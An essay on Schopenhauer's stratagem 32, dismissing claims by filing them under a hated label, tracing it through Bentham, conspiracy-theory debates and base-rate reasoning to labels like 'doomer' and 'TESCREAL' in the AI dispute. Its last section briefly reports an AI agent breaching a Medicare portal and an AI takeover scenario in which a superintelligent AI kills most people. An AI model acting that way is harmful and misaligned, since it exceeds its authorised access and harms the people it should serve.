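# Dismissal by label: Schopenhauer's stratagem 32 and its use in arguments about AI

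## What Schopenhauer wrote, and other names for the same move

Stratagem 32 is one of thirty-eight tricks for winning an argument that the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860) described in a manuscript of about 1830, known in English as *The Art of Being Right* or *The Art of Controversy*. The speaker dismisses an opponent's claim by putting it in a category the audience already hates. For example, calling a claim "atheism" can turn the audience against it before anyone has examined it. People still argue this way about religion and politics, and lately about artificial intelligence. One label used in arguments about AI is "doomer", a usually hostile word for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

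### The manuscript

Schopenhauer never published the whole work. He put a small part of it into *Parerga and Paralipomena*, his essay collection of 1851, explaining that such a close study of people's crooked ways no longer suited his temperament. His friend and executor Julius Frauenstädt printed a selection of the posthumous papers a few years after Schopenhauer's death, and Eduard Grisebach later re-edited them from the manuscripts in Berlin. T. Bailey Saunders translated the work into English in 1896, and Project Gutenberg put his translation online in 2004 in *The Essays of Arthur Schopenhauer; the Art of Controversy*. The German text, *Die Kunst, Recht zu behalten*, differs from Saunders's translation in a few places that matter for stratagem 32.

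The manuscript is about what Schopenhauer calls eristic dialectic, the art of winning a dispute whether or not one is right. He wants to keep it separate from logic, because whether a claim is true is a different question from whether bystanders accept it. Suppose a speaker offers a poor proof of a true claim. An opponent can win despite being wrong by refuting the proof, because the bystanders conclude that he has refuted the claim, even though other proofs of it may exist.

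Schopenhauer blames vanity for most of the dishonesty in arguments. People speak before they think, notice too late that they were mistaken, and still want to seem right. But he partly excuses them, because someone who gives way to the first strong counter-argument may find out later that they were right and just didn't think of the argument that would have saved them. So people learn to keep defending their position, partly out of dishonesty and partly out of something close to prudence.

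Schopenhauer says he wrote the tricks down mainly so that a debater can recognise and defeat them on the spot. He adds that even a debater with truth on his side must often use them, to beat his opponent with the opponent's own weapons. He draws a comparison with a fencing master, who does not ask who was right in the quarrel that led to the duel. Davies (2015), in *Eristic dialectic*, takes up this comparison, writing that the fencing master judges a move in debate less by the rules of logic than by whether it works.

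It is hard to say how seriously Schopenhauer meant the advice. Saunders warned in his preface that a good deal of it is ironical. Stoneman (2019), in *Schopenhauer's Philosophical Critique of the Art of Persuasion*, finds a deeper level beneath its cynical surface, which accepts that people will argue regardless of truth and equips them to do so. His intent matters little for stratagem 32, because an accurate description of the trick is as useful to its victim as to the person playing it.

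### Stratagem 32, clause by clause

The stratagem takes up barely a paragraph. Schopenhauer describes a short method of removing an assertion that stands in the speaker's way, "or, at any rate, of throwing suspicion on it". Saunders's translation is accurate here, since the German is *verdächtig machen*, to make suspect. This weaker aim matters because the speaker can succeed by making the audience wary enough to stop listening, without convincing anyone that the claim is false.

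The method is to put the claim in "some odious category". The German adjective is *verhaßt*, meaning "hated". The audience must hate the category, because the method would achieve nothing if only the speaker did.

Saunders's translation of the next clause is slightly off. In Saunders, the connection may be "only apparent, or else of a loose character". Schopenhauer wrote that the claim may be connected to the category *nur durch eine Ähnlichkeit oder sonst lose*, only through a resemblance or otherwise loosely. The German allows for a claim that does have something in common with the hated doctrine, though not enough to settle anything. The dismissal is harder to answer in that case, because a defender who denies any link will be wrong.

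Twelve examples follow:

- Three are Christian heresies, or what the Church treated as such. Manichaeism was a religion founded by the prophet Mani in third-century Persia, which taught that the world is a battleground between two independent powers, one good and one evil. Arianism held that Christ was a created being, below God the Father. Pelagianism held that people can choose the good without special help from God.
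- Eight are philosophical or religious positions: idealism, Spinozism, pantheism, naturalism, atheism, rationalism, spiritualism (the view that spirit is the basic reality, nothing to do with séances) and mysticism.
- The odd one out is Brownianism, a medical doctrine. The Scottish physician John Brown traced all disease to too much or too little stimulation, and treated a good deal of it with opium and alcohol.

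Schopenhauer cannot have believed that everything on this list was false. His own philosophy is a form of idealism, and in stratagem 3 he mentions that it upheld the Quietists, who were Christian mystics. Each of the twelve words, though, could frighten some audience.

The label "atheist" could also help end a career. In 1798 Johann Gottlieb Fichte, professor of philosophy at Jena, published an essay that identified God with the moral order of the world and rejected the idea of God as a separate substance. An anonymous pamphlet accused him of atheism. The government of Saxony confiscated the journal and threatened to keep its students away from Jena. Fichte protested in print that he was no atheist, then warned the government in Weimar that he would resign if it reprimanded him. It took him at his word, and he lost his chair in 1799. His threat contributed to that outcome, but the quarrel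 began with a question of classification, whether a man who equates God with the moral order is denying that God exists, and Saxony acted as though the answer were obvious.

According to Schopenhauer, anyone who makes this kind of objection takes two things for granted. The first is that the claim is identical with the category or at least contained in it (the membership assumption), so the speaker in effect cries out, "Oh, I have heard that before". The second is that somebody has already refuted the category completely, and that there is not a word of truth in it (the refutation assumption). In the German, which is slightly stronger on both points, the claim is *really* identical with the category, and the category *could not* contain a true word.

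Together, the two assumptions make a valid argument: the claim belongs to the category, everything in the category is false, therefore the claim is false. Neither assumption is a fallacy in itself, but the speaker hasn't argued for either.

The refutation assumption has to be so extreme because a doctrine like Manichaeism is a bundle of many claims, and a critic can refute the bundle by showing that one of them is false. That is enough if the opponent has asserted the whole bundle, but not if the opponent has asserted only one claim in it. If A, B and C are not all true, B may still be true. To get from "this belongs to Manichaeism" to "this is false", the speaker needs every part of Manichaeism to be false, and a doctrine of any size is very unlikely to be wrong about everything.

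Schopenhauer suggests no reply to stratagem 32, though he suggests replies to some of the others. For stratagem 31, in which a respected speaker pretends not to understand the opponent, he writes one out in full. Perhaps he thought that stating the two assumptions behind the label was enough to counter it.

### Loaded names and plain insults

Two other tricks in the manuscript are easy to confuse with this one. Stratagem 12 is about what to call a thing. If an opponent proposes an alteration, the speaker calls it an "innovation", because the word is invidious. What one person calls placing a man in safe custody, another calls throwing him into prison. One says "the clergy" and another "the priests" (the German, *Pfaffen*, is much ruder). Schopenhauer considers this the most frequent of all the tricks and says that people use it by instinct. He identifies the error as a subtle *petitio principii*,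 or begging the question, because the speaker puts his conclusion into the name and then presents it as something he found there.

Stratagem 12 differs from stratagem 32 in who makes the judgement. Someone who says "throwing into prison" judges the act himself through his choice of words. Calling a view "Arianism" relies on a judgement that other people have supposedly already made, at a council or in some famous book. In principle, a listener can look up what the Arians taught and what their critics replied. Schopenhauer's example of Catholics calling Protestants "heretics", which he gives under stratagem 12, falls about halfway between the two. The word refers to a past condemnation but doesn't say which doctrine the Church condemned, so a listener can't look the doctrine up.

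Stratagem 38, the last in the list, is to become personal, insulting and rude once the opponent is clearly winning. Schopenhauer calls this *argumentum ad personam* and distinguishes it from *ad hominem*, which for him means arguing from what the opponent has said or conceded. A personal insult abandons the subject altogether, while "that is Spinozism" is still, at least in form, about the assertion. "You are a Spinozist" both labels the view and attacks the person, which is probably why labels for views so readily become labels for people.

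### Bentham on names and classes

Jeremy Bentham, the English legal reformer and founder of utilitarianism, had already written about some of this. An editor compiled *The Book of Fallacies* (1824) from Bentham's unfinished papers on the bad arguments politicians use to block reform.

Bentham's "question-begging appellatives" correspond to stratagem 12, but his analysis goes further. Moral vocabulary includes neutral words (desire, habit), approving ones (industry, piety) and disapproving ones (lust, avarice). According to Bentham, a speaker who picks a disapproving word implicitly asserts that the thing deserves disapproval, which is normally the claim that needs proof. His main example is also "innovation". An opponent of an improvement would sound foolish attacking it as an improvement, so he looks for a more general word that undeniably covers it and has acquired a bad name. Since an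 improvement is something new, nobody can immediately show that "innovation" is the wrong word.

Bentham's example is a useful addition to Schopenhauer because the objection proves nothing even though the literal part of the membership assumption is true, since the improvement really is new. The writer Scott Alexander has since named a close relative of this error the noncentral fallacy. Bentham shows that the assumption about the category fails. If novelty condemns a measure, it also condemns the Reformation and the founding of the House of Commons, because everything established now was once an innovation.

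"Sweeping classifications" are even closer to stratagem 32. The speaker ascribes the bad properties of one member of a class to another, only because both go by the same name. Bentham gives two examples, "Crimes of Kings" and "Cruelties of Catholics". The first was the title of a pamphlet that circulated in France while Louis XVI's life was at stake. Such a catalogue of royal crimes may be entirely accurate and still contain no evidence about what Louis did. Unlike Schopenhauer's categories, which are doctrines, kings and Catholics are groups of people and can't be true or false as a whole, so the speaker can only list their worst members.

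Schopenhauer probably drew on Bentham for stratagem 12, but there is no evidence that he did so for stratagem 32. He says that he had inquired far and wide and knew of no earlier attempt at such a catalogue. Yet under stratagem 30 his German text cites a page of Bentham's *Tactique des assemblées législatives*, a reference missing from Saunders's translation. The second part of that work, published in French in 1816, was the treatise on fallacies. Both men give "innovation" as the disparaging word for a change, discuss "good in theory, bad in practice", and recommend the Athenian general Themistocles' reply to a man who threatened him, "Strike, but hear me". Some of this material was already in common use. Kant, for example, had devoted an essay to the saying about theory and practice in 1793.

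### Hitler, and guilt by association

The best-known modern relative is the *reductio ad Hitlerum*, named by Leo Strauss, a German-born political philosopher who taught in Chicago. In *Natural Right and History* (1953), Strauss saw that his criticism of the sociologist Max Weber would lead to the subject of Hitler, and he warned that a view is not refuted by the fact that Hitler happened to share it. The name is a pun on *reductio ad absurdum*, which refutes a claim by deriving a contradiction from it, and does not appear to come from Schopenhauer.

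Strauss's case shows how the refutation assumption can fail even when the membership assumption is true. Hitler may really have held the view, and hatred of the category is justified. But Hitler held thousands of opinions, many of them ordinary and correct, so neither point shows that this particular view is false.

Modern textbooks on fallacies use a wider term, guilt by association, for discrediting a claim or a person through a link to something disliked, without showing that the link bears on the claim. They usually treat it as a kind of ad hominem argument. The link can be a shared opinion, a friendship, a funder or only a name. Schopenhauer describes a version in stratagem 16, where he advises checking whether the opponent's proposition conflicts with the conduct of a sect the opponent has praised, or even of people who only pretend to belong to it.

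Bentham again gives the most careful treatment among these older works. Someone who attacks a measure because its proposer keeps bad company has to show that the company is bad, that the connection exists, and that it will lead the proposer to support harmful measures he would otherwise have left alone. Bentham grants that experience supports this last presumption in private life, but he argues that it loses much or all of its force in politics. People of every character turn up on both sides of almost any measure, and the mere need for information can bring together people who have nothing else in common.

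Bentham also describes links of name alone, where no contact is possible because the guilty parties are dead. His example is opposition to Catholic relief, the campaign to lift the legal restrictions on Catholics in Britain and Ireland. Opponents argued that earlier Catholics had burned people for their religion, and that present-day Catholics would do the same if they had the power. Bentham pointed to Saxony, Austria and France, where Catholic sovereigns gave Protestants the same security as Catholics. He also observed that the Church of England had continued burning people for their religion after Rome had stopped, and cited two men burnt under James I as "Anabaptists or Arians". If a shared name passes on guilt, the Anglicans making the argument were guilty too.

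Bentham conceded that when people who share a name also share an interest, the suspicion that they share designs is "not altogether destitute of weight". But the name is only a sign of the common interest, and it can remain in use after that interest is gone. He remarked that the Romans of his own day were not trying to recover the empire of the world.

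## How to test whether a label is doing the work of an argument

A listener can test any label with a short list of questions based on Schopenhauer's two assumptions, that the claim belongs to the category and that the category has already been refuted. The last two questions go beyond what he wrote. A claim can belong to a bad category without sharing what is bad about it, and a category that nobody has refuted can still be a reason for doubt.

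1. Write the label out as a syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion, using Schopenhauer's two assumptions as the premises. The word to watch is "everything", as in "everything in Arianism is false". Many speakers, if pressed, would only defend "most of it", and then the conclusion is only that the claim is probably false.
2. Ask what defines the category and whether this claim meets the definition. The definition has to stay the same throughout, because a speaker can use a broad one to get the claim in and a narrow one to condemn it.
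3. Ask what refuted the category, and whether that refutation reaches every member or only some. There should be an argument, an experiment or a record of failures that somebody can point to.
4. Ask what fault makes people hate the category, and whether this claim has it.
5. Ask how much the label still tells you once you have examined the claim's own evidence.

A claim can still be false when the label applied to it fails the test, but the speaker needs another argument to show that it is.

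### A label that passes

Suppose an inventor claims that a wheel with shifting weights will turn forever and drive a pump without fuel. An engineer says "that's a perpetual motion machine" and goes back to work.

The engineer is entitled to do that. A perpetual motion machine, in this sense, does work indefinitely without any supply of energy. The wheel meets the definition, since the pump uses energy and nothing replaces it. The law of conservation of energy rules such machines out, because energy can change form but the total never grows. The law applies to a machine's input and output, whatever is inside, so the engineer doesn't need to find the faulty part. Perpetual motion has a bad name because the machines don't work, and the law guarantees that this one doesn't either. A video of the wheel turning wouldn't change much, because a hidden motor would explain it without overturning physics.

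Someone still has to check whether the thing fits the label's definition. In the 1760s the London jeweller James Cox built a clock that never needed winding by hand, and he advertised it as a perpetual motion machine. Changes in air pressure moved a large quantity of mercury inside it, and the mercury wound the clock. It therefore had a supply of energy and was not a perpetual motion machine. An expert who dismissed it because perpetual motion is impossible would have wrongly concluded that the clock didn't work.

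### A label that fails

*The central fallacy* recounts that in 2012 Scott Alexander wrote about what he considered the worst argument in the world, which he named the noncentral fallacy. The argument is that because a thing belongs to a category, we should feel the same way about it as we do about a typical member, even though it is not typical.

Alexander's main example is a proposal to put up a statue of Martin Luther King for his nonviolent resistance to racism. An opponent objects that King was a criminal. This is true, since King knowingly broke a law against peaceful protest and went to jail for it, so the label passes step 2. Criminals are not a doctrine that can be refuted, so step 3 yields only reasons for disliking them. Alexander gives three: the typical criminal acts out of greed, preys on innocent people and damages society. King did none of this, so the label fails at step 4.

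Alexander calls the natural reaction, protesting that King was no criminal, a trap. It shifts the argument from the statue to King's record, and the opponent is right about the record. The correct reply is that King was the good kind of criminal, though Alexander admits that it is hard to make this reply work in a debate.

Barnett (2021), in *Defending the non-central fallacy*, objects that Alexander has described an argument hardly anyone makes. People who say "X is Y" usually mean that X shares whatever makes Y bad, and that others have overlooked this. Someone who calls animal farming cruelty may know that it isn't a typical case. Their point is that torture and child abuse are wrong because of the suffering they involve, and that farm animals suffer too.

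Barnett mainly cites the libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer, who defends the claim that "taxation is theft", another of Alexander's examples. Huemer imagines collecting for a charity by pointing a gun at well-off people in the street. We would call that theft however good the charity was, because it takes property without consent, and Huemer thinks the tax collector does the same. He still thinks a government may tax to prevent social collapse, just as a starving man may steal bread. But he thinks that if it would be wrong to steal for an art museum, it is wrong to tax for one.

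This is a better defence of Huemer than of the slogan, because Huemer names the feature he objects to and says how much follows from it. One reader replied to Barnett that anyone who can explain why a similarity matters can make the same argument without mentioning the category. Other readers began disputing whether taxpayers consent, a question that Huemer's argument depends on and that the word "theft" had hidden. Barnett's objection does affect how to use step 4. Before accusing a speaker of the noncentral fallacy, it helps to ask which fault the labelled thing is supposed to share with typical members of the category, since some speakers will have a good answer.

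A commenter on the original essay, which Alexander published as Yvain, raised a different difficulty. Some people think murder is wrong simply because it is murder, whatever harm it does. For them, belonging to the category is the fault, so a label that passes step 2 also passes step 4. Another commenter found it suspicious that people who claim to dislike a category for no further reason so often pick one whose members are usually harmful.

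*The central fallacy* also describes people who make the mistake in reverse, excusing a typical member of a category by pointing to a harmless, atypical one. They might argue that King was a criminal and a good man, so Al Capone can't have been that bad. In one of the paper's examples, someone answers worries about losing control of AI by saying that drivers lose control of their cars every day. A crash is a loss of control, but it harms a handful of people, and the worry was about one that could harm everyone.

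### Dismissing a claim without reading it

People often don't have time for the five steps. An editor or a busy scientist sees far more claims than anyone could examine, and examining a hopeless one leaves less time for better ones. A category is quick to recognise, and it may also provide a base rate, the share of its claims that turn out true, which gives a starting estimate for a particular claim before anyone examines it.

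The French Academy of Sciences reasoned this way in 1775, when it resolved to stop examining perpetual motion machines and solutions to squaring the circle. Squaring the circle means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses. Nobody proved this impossible until Ferdinand von Lindemann did in 1882. But the Academy had received more than seventy years of submissions from people who, in its experience, did not understand the problem, and it was right to rely on that base rate.

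It also had little to lose, because if a correct solution had existed, its author could have shown it to another mathematician. Wrongly dismissing an accusation against a government may do much more harm. Perini and van Schie (2024), in *Rethinking the "Conspiracy Crisis"*, argue that even an unlikely theory can deserve a look if its truth would matter enough. They also warn that people attribute the worst features of the least credible conspiracy theories to the whole category. One of their examples is surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). People dismissed questions about it as conspiracy theory until Edward Snowden leaked the agency's documents in 2013.

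### The dispute over "conspiracy theory"

Psychologists have run experiments on how the words "conspiracy theory" affect listeners, and philosophers have argued about whether it is fair to dismiss a claim by calling it one. Joel Buenting and Jason Taylor named the two sides of the philosophical debate in 2010. Generalists hold that we can assess the rationality of conspiracy theories without considering particular ones, and that the whole class therefore deserves suspicion. Particularists hold that we have to judge each theory on its evidence.

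Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, sides with the particularists and counts Brian Keeley, Charles Pigden, Kurtis Hagen and Lee Basham as allies. Dentith places Quassim Cassam, Keith Harris and Giulia Napolitano on the other side, and all three find something wrong with conspiracy theories or with the way people believe them. Most philosophers who write on the subject are particularists.

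The debate about an unfair label turned "generalist" into another label that people didn't want. Few scholars call themselves generalists. Boudry and Napolitano (2023) remark in *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism* that more are accused of generalism and deny it. Steve Clarke, one of the three generalists on Buenting and Taylor's original list, answered that he had always thought it rational to believe in the Watergate conspiracy, so he couldn't be dismissing conspiracy theories as a class.

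Boudry and Napolitano trace much of the quarrel to step 2. If a conspiracy theory is any theory about a secret plot, particularism is obviously true, because the term then covers Watergate and the standard account of September 11, in which members of al-Qaeda plotted the attacks. If a conspiracy theory is by definition an *unfounded* theory about a plot, generalism is obviously true.

Neither definition is much use for dismissing a claim quickly. The claim is easy to classify under the broad definition, but some claims that fit it are true, so no refutation applies to all of them. The narrow definition covers only unfounded claims, so the speaker must first show that this claim is unfounded, and the label then adds nothing. The dismissal looks quick only if the speaker uses the broad definition to classify the claim and the narrow one to condemn it.

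Dentith and Tsapos (2024), in *Why We Should Talk about Generalism and Particularism*, deny that the dispute is only about words. Particularists argue for the neutral definition because you can't find out what is wrong with believing conspiracy theories if you start by assuming that something is. Some particularists, including Hagen and David Coady, define conspiracy theories more narrowly, as theories at odds with an official account, but still reject dismissing them as a class. Thorpe and Kallestrup (2025), in *Genuine Generalism*, agree that the dispute as it stands is verbal, but try to revive it by working out what people ordinarily mean by the term. In their analysis, a conspiracy theory is a theory that the testimony of better-placed people undermines, and generalism follows. A speaker who uses the label in this sense still has to tell the listener who the better-placed people are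 and what they have testified.

*Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories* (Noordhof, 2025) takes a middle position that fits step 3 well. It rejects blanket suspicion of theories about plots but identifies four features that each count against believing a theory. One is that the theory contradicts an official story well supported by the relevant experts. Contradicting an official story without that support is not enough. Noordhof mentions the British government's "dodgy dossier" on Iraq, which was official but, according to reports at the time, partly copied from an old PhD thesis. A theory with one of the four features may still be true, but its evidence has to outweigh that feature.

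Particularists can accept much of this. In *Some Conspiracy Theories*, Dentith (2023) treats the generalists' criticisms as useful guidelines for appraising particular theories, so long as nobody applies them to the whole class. The track record is still in dispute. Harris argues that nearly all past conspiracy theories that contradicted the experts were false, so a new one deserves a low probability before anyone considers its evidence. In a conference talk, Dentith (2026) replied that this kind of generalism is too weak to justify the dismissive attitude that Harris encourages, and that any version strong enough to justify it is false. Both may be right, since strong evidence can make a theory probable even if its initial probability was low.

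### What a base rate is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the claims in some category are true. A certain kind of evidence turns up for 80% of the true claims and 4% of the false ones, so it is 20 times likelier to turn up if a claim is true. Out of 2,000 claims, 100 are true and 1,900 are false, and the evidence turns up for 80 of the true ones and 76 of the false ones. Finding this evidence therefore raises the probability that a claim is true from 5% to about 51% (80 out of 156).

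The general rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is to multiply the odds by the strength of the evidence. Odds of 5 to 95, multiplied by 20, become 100 to 95, which is again a probability of about 51%. A claim that someone could reasonably have dismissed at the start is now about as likely to be true as false.

That calculation assumes that the claim belongs to the category. If membership is only 50% likely, and 30% of comparable claims outside the category are true, the starting probability is half of 5% plus half of 30%, or 17.5%. The same evidence raises it to about 81%. So doubt about step 2 makes a large difference even when nobody disputes the category's bad record.

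Both results assume that the evidence is equally strong whether or not the claim belongs to the category. This means the evidence is as likely to appear for a true claim inside the category as for a true claim outside it, and the same holds for false claims. This assumption may not hold. Dentith reports Napolitano's view that people who believe conspiracy theories will find a way to dismiss any evidence against those theories. If they can also make a false theory fit the facts nearly as well as a true one, a good fit is weak evidence for the theory. Evidence that is only twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would raise a probability of 5% to just under 10%.

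In these terms, stratagem 32's assumption that the whole category has already been refuted amounts to a base rate of zero. Zero multiplied by 20, or by a million, is still zero, so someone who believed that a category contained no truth would have no reason to look at evidence for anything in it. Conservation of energy comes close to justifying that attitude towards the inventor's wheel, but a poor track record doesn't justify it towards conspiracy theories or doomsday predictions.

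A category's bad record still counts after the claim is examined, though. Someone who ignored the category and started at 50% would put the claim at 95% on the same evidence, instead of 51%. The gap shrinks as the evidence gets stronger, until the label hardly matters. With evidence 2,000 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, the two starting points lead to about 99% and 99.95%.

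An examiner can also count the label twice. If most claims in a category fail because they rest on a single anonymous witness, their record is a poor guide to a claim that rests on documents anyone can inspect. The examiner should start instead from the record of documented claims, if there is one. A label can provide a starting estimate, and a person with no time may have to stop there, but only examining the claim can show whether it is one of the 5%.

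## Four labels in the AI dispute, put to the test

People who want AI to advance quickly often call those who fear it "doomers" or members of a cult. Critics of fast development use "accelerationist" in return, and "TESCREAL" covers people from both groups.

### "Cult"

In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* that California is famous for its cults, from the Peoples Temple to the Manson Family, and that "AI risk" had developed into another. He then quoted Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a sudden event will transform society, and added references to AI in square brackets. For example, he glossed the believers' "new, purified world" as "AI bans".

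A ban on a technology falls well short of a purified world. The definition fits best in its belief in a coming transformation that will change everything, but Andreessen holds such a belief too. He expects every child to have an AI tutor offering "the machine version of infinite love". When he published a manifesto for technology four months later, an article carried by the Genetic Literacy Project called it more a religious catechism than a manifesto, because it was full of sentences beginning "We believe". That comparison is no better than his, since a belief can resemble a religious one and still be true.

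The accusation combines a claim about a group with a claim about AI. Evidence can support the claim about the group, for example by showing that the group cuts members off from outsiders or punishes doubt. Andreessen linked to a former participant's account of two organisations run by rationalists, a community that grew up around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and tries to improve how people reason. In the 2023 post *Against TESCREALISM*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog considered a similar complaint about Leverage Research, a group of about 20 people. The blogger answered that Sarah Lawrence College once had a small cult as well, and nobody thinks that discredits the college. To condemn the wider movement, a critic would have to show that such groups are typical of it.

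Even then, the critic would have learned little about what advanced AI will do. If members believe in the danger only because their friends do, a thousand believers are hardly better evidence than one. But an argument or experiment that outsiders can check is no weaker for coming from a group with bad habits. Many outsiders are worried too, though they may be wrong. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control.

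The literary scholar Alan Jacobs annotated Andreessen's essay and objected that shouting "cult" doesn't answer the question of whether AI will kill us all, though Jacobs sees no plausible way that it could. Andreessen also argues that AI isn't alive and so can't want anything. Unlike the label, this argument is about AI, but it isn't convincing, because a chess program isn't alive either and can still beat a human player.

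### Failed doomsdays

The word "millenarian" has a better argument behind it. People have been predicting the end of the world for thousands of years, and every prediction whose date has passed was wrong, so the base rate of such predictions coming true looks close to zero.

A correct forecast of extinction would leave nobody to record it. Suppose people have made 20 such forecasts, and either these forecasts are never right or each had a 10% chance of being right. An observer watching safely from another planet would be certain to see all 20 fail in the first case, but would have only a 12% chance of seeing that in the second, so 20 failures would favour the first by about 8 to 1. People on Earth who are still around to count will find 20 failures in either case, so the count doesn't help them choose between the two. Some philosophers dispute this last step because they think being alive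 is itself evidence that the past risks were low.

Doomsday forecasts are still open to some scrutiny. Smaller disasters leave survivors, who can check whether anyone predicted them. We can also look at why the old forecasts failed. Many relied on scripture or numerology, so they are a poor guide to a forecast based on how AI systems behave. Someone who predicts an AI catastrophe usually also has to predict what AI will be able to do in the years before it, and everyone can check those predictions.

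Andreessen says that every important new technology has set off a moral panic, and he cites a broader record, the Pessimists Archive, which collects such panics. Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the archive. This gap is easier to fix, because correct warnings about ordinary harms survive. In 1925, for example, the physician Alice Hamilton correctly warned against putting lead in petrol. A collection of false alarms can't provide a base rate unless it also includes the true ones. Andreessen concedes that many new technologies have had bad outcomes, and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about.

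The label "cult" fails the test as an argument about AI. Nobody has refuted every belief that a cult might hold, and people hate cults mainly for their coercion and violence, which are faults of conduct rather than belief.

### "Doomer"

Before the AI dispute, people on internet forums about oil depletion used "doomer" for those who expected industrial society to collapse. The word can be a neutral description when applied to AI, though there is no agreement on how high a probability of catastrophe makes someone a doomer. Scott Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and he gave the higher figure in an essay explaining why he was less of a doomer than some people.

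In his 2023 essay, Andreessen uses the word much more broadly, to cover people who fear extinction, worry about hate speech and misinformation, or think automation will destroy jobs. He also says professional AI safety experts and AI ethicists "are paid to be doomers". By this definition, someone who wants a rule against biased hiring software could be a doomer even if they think talk of extinction is nonsense. The investor David Sacks later spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The broad sense fails the second step of the test because the speaker uses one definition to classify people and another to make them look ridiculous.

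The psychologist Steven Pinker uses the label "doomer" more carefully. In September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had called people like him paranoid and preposterous. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He stood by his claim that most "doomer scenarios" are preposterous, including the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips, but he denied that attacking an idea means attacking a person. In November, Pinker (2026) tried to distinguish AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* His example of doom is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote. In one of its possible endings, a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should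 regulate it without banning it. Pinker therefore isn't using "doomer" for everyone who wants safety rules.

He also argues, without relying on the label, that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

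Alexander (2026) had already answered this in October, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, before Pinker's longer essay appeared. He argued that his case needs nothing so philosophical. Each generation of models has been more capable than the last, he said, with many abilities improving together, and nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of human level. In 2023 Pinker had pointed out that chatbots couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and had doubted that they would improve exponentially. Chatbots soon learned to solve such problems. Alexander is right that Pinker underestimated the technology. This weakens one reason for ruling out an AI that kills people, but it doesn't establish that a more capable system would try to, or that it would succeed.

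The line between safety and doom is also hard to draw. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal, and concludes that the real danger is mundane and that the companies' fixation on a "machine god" is making it worse. Someone worried about extinction could draw a different lesson from it. An agent that breaks into systems is a safety problem today, but the dispute is about what the same behaviour would lead to in a far more capable system, and calling one case "safety" and the other "doom" doesn't settle that.

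Pinker has also dismissed Alexander's probabilities as "moods with decimal points". He is right that they are not based on any record of past AI catastrophes. But an estimate of one in a million would have the same problem, so the lack of a record is no reason to think the risk is small.

An older remark of Pinker's mixes a good objection about reasoning with an irrelevant one about group membership. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him saying that people worried about AI extinction share a bad habit of thought, "not to mention membership", with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. (Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, and parts of it fund and staff AI safety work.) The habit he means is building long chains of doubtful assumptions. The worry is fair, since ten independent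 steps, each 90% likely, are only 35% likely to all be true. A critic can look for the weak steps and argue about them.

### "TESCREAL"

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Brennan gives short definitions in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Transhumanists want to enhance human bodies and minds with technology. Extropians want to settle space and create many kinds of "posthuman" minds, and cosmists want much the same. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future, and longtermists believe that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

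In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres ask why so many organisations are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an all-purpose system more capable than anything we have now. They argue that the values behind much of this effort come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the eugenicists remain widespread among the people building AGI. As a result, they say, AI systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders evade accountability.

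Torres has given several reasons for treating the seven as one bundle. They share an ancestry, since Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also a leading figure in the British Eugenics Society. They also share members and the aim of a technological utopia, and they have a lot of influence in AI. Torres traces both the people who promote AI and those who fear it back to this bundle in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

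Brennan thinks the idea is useful up to a point. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that intelligence descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. But Torres often writes as though anyone who holds one of the seven views holds them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without being a transhumanist.

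*Against TESCREALISM* shows how easily such a bundle can mislead. A critic of democracy could invent "Demotism", the family of ideologies that claim to rule in the name of the people, and put fascism and communism in it. He could then list the millions Demotists have killed without saying what is wrong with democracy.

Torres has replied that effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare don't count as TESCREALists. Globaia, in its summary of the 2024 paper, similarly notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all of the views, and that the paper is about the ideologies driving the race to AGI. This answers Brennan's objection but weakens the label, because a critic can no longer discredit somebody by pointing out that they are an effective altruist, and has to show which of the views they hold.

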